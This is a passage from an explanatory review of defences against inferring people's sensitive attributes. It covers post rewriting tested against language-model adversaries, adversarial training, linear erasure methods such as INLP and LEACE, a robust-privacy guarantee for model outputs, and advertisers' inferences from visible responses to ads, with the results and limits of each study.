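In Staab and colleagues' main test, GPT-4 was both the defender and the final adversary, so the adversary was no stronger than the defender. With Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3 Opus as the adversary instead, the results were similar for the first four rounds. After the fifth, GPT-4 rated its own rewriting about four points too favourably. Kim and colleagues tested a small defender against the larger GPT-4, but the defender had learned to rewrite from GPT-4o, a related model that might miss the same clues as GPT-4.

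Of the three defences, RLAA faced the hardest test, against an adversary more than 80 times the size of the defender and from a different developer. The RLAA paper repeats the test with GPT-4o, but it doesn't guarantee protection against stronger models or against adversaries who already know something about the writer.

In all three studies, the adversary was a general-purpose language model following instructions. Text rewriting has therefore not yet been tested against an adversary retrained on rewritten text, the kind of test AttriGuard underwent. An adversary could easily produce training examples by running the tool on public posts by people whose attributes are known. A model trained on these examples might learn, for instance, that the tool's users who write "late shift" are unusually likely to be nurses.

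Defences that insert false clues could share BlurMe's weakness. IncogniText, one such defence, cut correct guesses about the conversations to 12% in RLAA's tests, the lowest of any method in the table. But if such a tool always inserted clues to the wrong value of an attribute that has only two, an adversary who recognised the tool's style could reverse the guess.

The tests provide even less evidence about long posting histories. Staab and colleagues excluded profiles of more than about 700 words, and the other two studies mostly used single comments or short exchanges. Suppose each rewritten post still contains a faint clue that is 1.2 times as common among women as among men. If the probability that the writer is a woman starts at 50%, one post raises it to only 55%. Ten such posts with independent clues would raise it to 86%, and 20 would raise it to 97%. Real clues overlap, so the probability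 would rise more slowly, but a tool that checked each post separately could still approve all 20.

A tool could instead check each new post against everything the user has already published, though this would take more computing power. Khan and colleagues' work on tracing guesses to particular posts could help the tool find which posts to rewrite. But many of the clues would be in old posts, and rewriting those would not change copies that other people have already saved.

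## Tests of defences built into models and platforms

People can alter a post before they share it, but only the company that builds the model or runs the platform can control what the model infers about them internally, what its answers reveal, or who sees how they responded to an ad.

### Why deleting the column is not enough

The simplest measure is to delete the sensitive attribute from the data before training a model, but this does little if proxies remain. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) used the medical records of over 55,000 patients, with the age column deleted, to train a neural network to predict whether a patient's score on an index of mortality risk was above zero. An adversary then saw only the network's representation of each patient (a list of numbers) and the ages of some patients to learn from. It put 32.5% of the other patients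 in the right one of nine age bands, compared with 16% for always guessing the most common band. The representations could still reveal age because older people have different medical histories from younger ones.

A representation can also reveal an attribute that has almost nothing to do with the task. Song and Shmatikov trained another network to tell men from women in a set of face photos where race and gender were nearly unrelated. An adversary could use its representations to identify the person's race correctly 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. The result was almost the same when all the faces in the training data were of one race. The network had apparently learned general features of faces that are useful for more than telling men from women.

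### Training a network to hide an attribute

In *adversarial training*, a second network tries to read the sensitive attribute from the first network's representation, and the first learns to defeat it. The two networks have opposing goals:

- The second network minimises its error in guessing the attribute.
- The first minimises (error on its own task) − λ × (the second network's error).

The constant λ sets how much weight the first network's training gives to hiding the attribute. If raising one of the numbers in the representation would help the second network predict the attribute, training pushes the first network to lower that number.

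Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried this on tweets. Their tasks included predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative and whether it mentioned another user. Each attribute had two values in equal numbers, so guessing would be right half the time. By the end of training, the second network was right about 50% of the time, which looked like complete success. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a fresh classifier of the same design on the finished representations.

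| Task and hidden attribute | Attribute guessed, no defence | Attribute guessed, after defence | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood; race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions; race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions; gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions; age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The defence removed some of the information, but much less than the score during training suggested. On tweets not used in training, the fresh classifier did even better, correctly guessing race from the mood representations 59.7% of the time. A program assigned the race labels based on each writer's location and choice of words, so the labels partly measure dialect, which is unusually easy to detect in text.

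Rare words seem to be part of the explanation. The tweets that fresh classifiers consistently got right contained rarer words than the others, and a network trained on only a few examples of a word has little chance to unlearn its link with one group. Using five opposing networks at once cut the fresh classifier's accuracy on mood and race to 54.8%, but with ten, the first network could not learn its task.

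Song and Shmatikov's later results were mixed. Adversarial training hardly protected the patients' ages, which the adversary still guessed correctly 32.0% of the time. It cut the adversary's accuracy at guessing race from face photos to 53%, but an adversary that first learned to convert the censored representations back into uncensored ones reached 59%. On a set of tweets, adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy at its own task from 76% to 58%, while the adversary's success at identifying the author fell only from 38% to 34%.

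Another method, which penalises the network for retaining information, worked well in one case. The network had to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, and the adversary tried to identify the exact type of scene. The adversary's accuracy fell from 31% to 2%, close to guessing, and the network lost less than two points of accuracy. Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring can't prevent this kind of leakage without destroying accuracy. That conclusion is too strong given this result, but it seems true of several of their other tasks.

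### Erasing an attribute from a finished representation

Adversarial training changes how a network learns. Linear erasure instead edits representations that already exist. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the representation.
2. Flatten the representation along the direction that the classifier used, so that its score is the same for everyone.
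3. Train another classifier on what is left, and repeat until none can beat the majority guess.

Before INLP, a linear classifier could perfectly separate representations of words with male associations from those of words with female associations. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network could still classify the words with 85% accuracy.

INLP also damages other information, because each round removes a direction that may have had other uses. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that does the job in one step. It rests on a proof that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess, under the usual ways of scoring errors, if and only if every group has the same average representation. The method makes the averages equal while changing the data as little as possible:

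new x = x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

Here W rescales the numbers in the representation so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, P picks out the part linked to the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In a test on short biographies, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at guessing gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Two groups with equal averages can still differ in ways that a nonlinear classifier can detect. Suppose that after erasure each man's representation is 0, while half the women have −1 and half have 1. Both groups average 0, so a logistic regression trained on these values gives everyone the same probability, but a neural network can easily learn that 0 means a man. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove this nonlinear information by using neural networks in place of INLP's linear classifiers. However,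 *LEACE* conjectures that no method can protect against every nonlinear adversary without damaging the data, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to face photos, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair to keep and one to hide. On new photos, linear adversaries trying to infer the hidden attribute had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, while neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

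### When the task and the attribute overlap

He and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. They imagined the hospital sharing representations of the X-rays so that others could learn to detect collapsed lungs. The representations would hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs are closely linked, since 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

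After LEACE, the representations still revealed information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis gave. Among patients with the *same* diagnosis, an adversary could predict the tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. A hospital could miss this if it compared only the overall scores, because an adversary with the representations but not the diagnosis scored 0.804, while someone who knew only the diagnosis scored 0.886. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned of this problem in 2020, noting that gender might be hidden in a data set as a whole but still be predictable among the nurses.

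He and colleagues proved that the problem is unavoidable for linear methods when the task and the attribute are related. Suppose a score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. It contains no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, but it averages 0.88 for patients with tubes and 0.11 for those without, so it fails LEACE's requirement of equal averages. Lowering the score by 0.77 for everyone with a tube makes the averages equal. But a patient with a collapsed lung then scores 0.23 with a tube and 1 without, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score whether the patient has a tube. The score is also less useful for diagnosis, because a patient with a collapsed lung and a tube, at 0.23, is hard to distinguish from a patient with neither, at 0.

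In practice, a linear model's AUC for detecting collapsed lungs fell considerably, from 0.907 to 0.731, although a neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. A modified version of LEACE, which equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis, reduced the linear model's AUC by only 0.042. However, it did not stop the adversary, whose AUC among patients with the same diagnosis was 0.767. An older method designed for medical images made the tube easier for neural networks to detect within each diagnosis than it was in the unprotected data.

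The X-ray results come from one pair of attributes, and only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results on face images support the main point that neural networks can undo linear erasure. He and colleagues advise anyone worried about adversaries who use neural networks to restrict access to the data as well.

Some developers claim only that their defence stops anyone from reconstructing the original input. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, a paper from a company, makes this claim for a method that reduced images of handwritten digits to two numbers each and still identified 98.6% of the digits. Preventing reconstruction is different from preventing the inference of sensitive attributes, since the adversaries who guessed race from tweets did not need to reconstruct the tweets.

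### Answers that stay the same across a range

A model's output can also reveal an attribute of the person it classifies. Suppose an insurer's model labels a customer "high risk", and an adversary sees the label and knows everything in the customer's record except their age. The adversary can work out which ages would have produced that label.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, propose making the answer provably the same across a range of inputs. A person's record x has (R, α)-robust privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α,

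f(x′) = f(x) for every record x′ less than a distance R from x

where f is the model's answer. If the range covers ages 45 to 59, the label can't help anyone decide between 47 and 57. With α set to 0.01, an adversary who sees only the answer and must say which of two such records produced it will be right at most 50.5% of the time.

To achieve this, the company adds random noise to the record, runs the model, repeats this thousands of times and releases the most common answer. The guaranteed distance is

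R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the size of the noise, p₁ is a cautious estimate of the winning answer's share of the votes, p₂ is the same for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. If the noise in age is 10 years and the vote splits 90% to 10%, the guarantee covers about 12.8 years in each direction.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 insurance records. For each customer labelled "high risk", the adversary searched for the youngest age that would still get that label, treating 60 as the oldest possible age. The table shows the results with 5,000 noisy copies per answer.

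| Noise (σ) | Accuracy | Median range of possible ages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.5 years |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 23.4 years |
| 0.6 | 92.9% | 27.7 years |
| 1.0 | 84.2% | 30.0 years |

Without protection, the adversary could typically conclude that the customer was between about 36 and 60. The most noise widened that range to 30 to 60, a small gain for a defence that leaves about 16 customers in 100 without a correct label. At the lowest noise level, the formal guarantee added nothing because it covered about five years in each direction, and the unprotected model already left the adversary at least that uncertain.

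The unprotected model's perfect accuracy suggests that the "high risk" label follows a fixed rule based on the other columns. Real decisions are usually messier, and may reveal an attribute less precisely even without protection. The guarantee also applies to only one answer at a time. An adversary who sees answers from two companies can combine the ranges, and one who knows that most high-risk customers are over 50 can guess accordingly. The guarantee for individual attributes covers only numerical ones, such as age, because it depends on some values being closer together than others, so it would need adapting for religion.

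Robust Privacy did better against a different attack, in which an adversary reconstructs typical faces from a face recognition model's training data by repeatedly adjusting an image and checking the model's output. It cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 21% while keeping accuracy at 98.4%. Differentially private training gave similar protection only when accuracy fell to 61.7%, and even then it added too little noise for its formal guarantee to be meaningful. Robust Privacy did not stop an adversary from copying a model's overall behaviour by querying it many times.

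### What advertisers learn from who responds

Chen and colleagues inferred Facebook users' attributes from the ads they saw, even when the users ignored those ads. Li (2026), in *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads*, studied what an advertiser can learn when people visibly like or comment on an ad. The advertiser chooses who sees each ad, for example people interested in running. If Dana likes that ad and the platform shows her name, the advertiser learns that she is probably interested in running. By combining clues from many ads, the advertiser can infer something Dana never disclosed, such as an interest in health problems.

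A hypothetical series of 160 ads shows how slowly the evidence builds up. Suppose half of all users have the attribute, and each ad draws a visible response from 0.8% of them and 0.5% of everyone else. Each response multiplies the odds that a user has the attribute by 1.6, while each ad without a response multiplies them by 0.997. After all 160 ads, the probability that a user has the attribute falls from 50% to 38% if they never responded. It is about 50% if they responded once and 72% if they responded three times.

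Li simulated 8,000 invented users and 160 ad campaigns, and repeated the simulation 56 times with different random choices, ad topics and response rates. The attribute was an interest in health. Li describes four kinds of attack:

- A Bayesian attack multiplies the clues as in the example above.
- A supervised attack trains a classifier on other invented users whose attribute is known.
- A third attack compares treating silence as a sign that the user lacks interest with treating it as missing information, since the user may never have seen the ad.
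- An adaptive attack chooses each new campaign to reduce the uncertainty as much as possible for the money.

The main results cover only the first two attacks. Both had an AUC of 0.64 when users averaged about one visible response each, and 0.65 when responses were more frequent. The Bayesian attack reached at least 70% confidence for only 17% of users in the first case and 30% in the second. Li does not show whether the adaptive attack would have saved money.

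Narrower targeting did not help the advertiser. Ads aimed at people who met one condition gave an AUC of 0.63, but with three conditions it fell to 0.50, because too few people saw the ads and responded. What the platform disclosed made a large difference:

| What the advertiser sees | AUC, fewer responses | AUC, more responses |
|---|---|---|
| Names of everyone who responds | 0.636 | 0.654 |
| Names, if enough people respond | 0.636 | 0.654 |
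| A random selection of names | 0.592 | 0.609 |
| Names for some types of response only | 0.584 | 0.601 |
| Totals only | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Li concludes that disclosure policy is the strongest control. The ranking is plausible, but the score of 0.500 for totals is not really a test result, because the attacks needed a history for each user and totals provide none. Li leaves attacks that use the totals themselves for later work. Such attacks matter because, as the census studies show, enough published counts can expose an individual. The minimum number of responses had no effect because it was too low to hide many names.

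Because the population is invented, the study does not test how large the risk is in practice. Li's simulator sets how strongly an interest in health affects responses to each ad, and the AUC of 0.64 depends on that setting. Li describes the users as calibrated with public data but also suggests real demographic and survey figures as a possible extension, so it is unclear how closely the users resemble a real population. People who comment on ads may be unusual in ways the simulation misses. A real advertiser could also click on Dana's name and read her profile, which might reveal far more than her response did.

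### Who has a reason to use them

| Defence | Protects against | Main gap | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the attribute from representations | Recipients who use simple models | Neural networks | From almost nothing to a large loss of accuracy |
| Robust Privacy | Someone who sees a single answer | Other answers and population patterns | 7 to 16 points of accuracy for a wider age range |
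| Showing advertisers only totals | Advertisers who link responses to names | Repeated totals | Not measured |

A hospital that shares X-ray data has a good reason to try erasure, because it is responsible for its patients' privacy and much of the loss in accuracy falls on the researchers who receive the data. It also has the records of chest tubes needed to fit the method. An American car lender would find it harder to remove race from its model. It would usually have only estimates of race based on surnames and addresses, and would risk erasing the wrong thing for people whose race it had misjudged.

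An insurer has less reason to adopt Robust Privacy. The insurer already knows the customer's age, so the defence protects only against others who see the decision, such as someone looking at the customer's screen. To get that protection, the insurer has to run its model thousands of times per answer and deal with complaints about wrong labels. A company has more reason to adopt the defence if it routinely passes its decisions to third parties or wants to protect the faces in its training data.

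Showing advertisers only totals needs no new technology, but platforms earn money from advertisers, who may want to know who is interested and to reply to comments. Comments are often public, so removing names from an advertiser's report would achieve little if the advertiser could read the same names under the ad. Hiding who liked an ad but showing who commented would be easier for both sides to accept. In Li's simulation, showing names for only some types of response removed a little over a third of the advertiser's advantage over guessing.
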